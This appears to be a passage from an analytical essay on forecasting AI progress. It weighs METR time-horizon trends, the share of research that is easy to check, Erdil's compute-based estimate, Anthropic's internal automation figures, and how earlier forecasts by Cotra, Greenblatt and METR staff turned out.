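Greenblatt thinks relatively little of today's AI research is easy to check. Agents can cheaply test a faster version of an experiment if they have an exact description of it, and they can build well-specified internal tools. But checking a change to a full-scale training run requires an expensive experiment, and choosing and interpreting experiments takes judgment.

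If AI gets better only at the checkable part of research, the rest of the work limits the overall speedup. If the checkable part takes 30% of researchers' time and AI does it instantly, the other 70% still takes as long as before, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. If the checkable part takes 60%, research goes 2.5 times as fast. The real limit may be higher, because researchers could redesign their work to make more use of what AI does well. For example, Greenblatt suggests that AI systems that are very fast at engineering but have mediocre judgment could still speed up AI research a lot if humans supplied some of the ideas.

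Forecasters have also often been wrong about which tasks would stay hard for computers. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, who wrote that computers would be most productive where people could specify a problem and easily evaluate success. That sounds much like Wei's law. But they also thought programmers would have to write procedures for every contingency, which deep learning soon proved wrong. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

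Erdil concludes that trends are useful for forecasting tasks AI can already do to some extent, but underestimate progress on tasks it can't do at all. For those, he starts from the fact that the human brain can do them. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm with at most about $10^{45}$ calculations, while AI developers had used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ in total by early 2025. If the amount needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall within any power of ten in between, then a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten. This gives a 20% chance of finding one by then, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. He then argues that the true probability is significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

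This estimate doesn't rely on benchmarks, so the difference between checkable and uncheckable work doesn't bias it. But the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely has little support. Erdil's historical examples are more persuasive, though they show only that AI can suddenly become good at new kinds of work, not when it will.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers offer some hints that AI skill at coding may carry over to research ideas after a delay. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop", and credited humans with the ideas OpenAI had sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These are a few recollections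 about two models, however, and the difference could also reflect chance or different ways of assigning credit.

### Reasons the trend might change

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing. If developers spent 1% of their computing on reinforcement learning and increased that amount tenfold a year, it would use all of their computing after two years, assuming the total stayed the same. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

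The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year. It could still come in 2027, but it could be hard to notice because AI itself may be speeding up progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

Very long tasks may also be easier than their length suggests, because teams can often split them up. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might be able to make steady progress on projects of almost any size, and measured horizons would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Splitting up the work would also be less effective for research, where the results of one step often determine the next.

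Forecasts also depend on the curve chosen to extend a trend. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027.

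On this measure, Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a human supervises, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean full automation. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

### How much each error delays a forecast

Suppose the horizon on real work is $g$ times shorter than on METR's tasks and doubles every $d$ months. The time until it reaches 216 hours is

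$$T = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{216\,g}{27}\right).$$

If there is no gap, $g$ is 1 and the formula gives the original 11 months. If real horizons are 32 times shorter, which is close to Naam's lower figure, AI needs five more doublings. These take 18 months at the benchmark's pace. Slower growth then adds more:

| Horizon on real work, compared with METR's tasks | Time per doubling | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
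|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.6 months | 3 | 11 | October 2027 |
| The same | 7 months | 3 | 21 | August 2028 |
| 32 times shorter | 3.6 months | 8 | 29 | April 2029 |
| 32 times shorter | 7 months | 8 | 56 | July 2031 |

Because horizons grow exponentially, a 32-fold gap in level delays the forecast date by only 18 months at the faster pace, however distant the target. Slower growth adds 3.4 months for every doubling needed to reach the target, which comes to 10 months for a target three doublings away and 27 months for one eight doublings away. The two delays are equal for a target a little over five doublings away.

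Slower growth in real-world horizons also widens the gap over time. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-world horizons every seven, a 32-fold gap becomes roughly 300-fold in two years. Whether the gap is growing, as Naam claims, therefore matters more for long-range forecasts than how large it is now.

OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough forecast without METR's tasks. If the 50% horizon in those figures keeps growing from October 2026 at the two rates estimated above, it will reach 216 hours in 22 to 33 months, between August 2028 and July 2029. That is one to two years later than the simple forecast but well before the latest date in the table. This forecast assumes that a trend on tasks of two to eight hours will hold for tasks of five weeks, and that OpenAI's classifier can detect success on them.

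These dates are for completing half of such tasks. An employer who needs 80% success would have to wait longer, and how much longer depends heavily on how many tasks are impossible.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Claude Opus 4.6's early result, Cotra guessed instead that horizons on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by December.

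METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's original forecast than to the revised one. But it comes from a new, harder set of tasks, and METR's older tasks had become too easy to set an upper limit on the best models' horizons. Horizons on the older kind of task might therefore be much longer than 27 hours. If they aren't, Cotra's revised forecast was less accurate than the original.

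METR staff made similar predictions in an informal poll, when one of the latest results was a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. If the final figure is 27 hours, both averages will have been on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier scores would be about 0.10 and 0.08, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

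The poll's figures depended on METR still reporting a comparable number, and respondents thought there was a roughly 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer. That caution was justified, because METR has since changed its tasks.

Greenblatt's forecasts moved in the same direction as Cotra's. By March 2026, he had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, mainly because agents did so well on large, easily checked software projects. He called these guesses unstable. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold overall, mostly because of AI, although its plausible range starts at 1.3.

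Companies' own targets are harder to judge. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. The claim can still be true because the definition allows human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be just as hard to judge unless the company defines success more precisely.

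People also disagree about whether *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast or too slow. Mowshowitz writes that AI's speedup of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times what OpenAI's and Google's models can do at 80% success on real work. Even his benchmark-based estimates are only about a third of the scenario's. AI could be ahead of schedule on research speedup and far behind on task length.

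The AI Futures Project's autumn 2026 update, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, relies partly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, so readers can't check some of the update's evidence.
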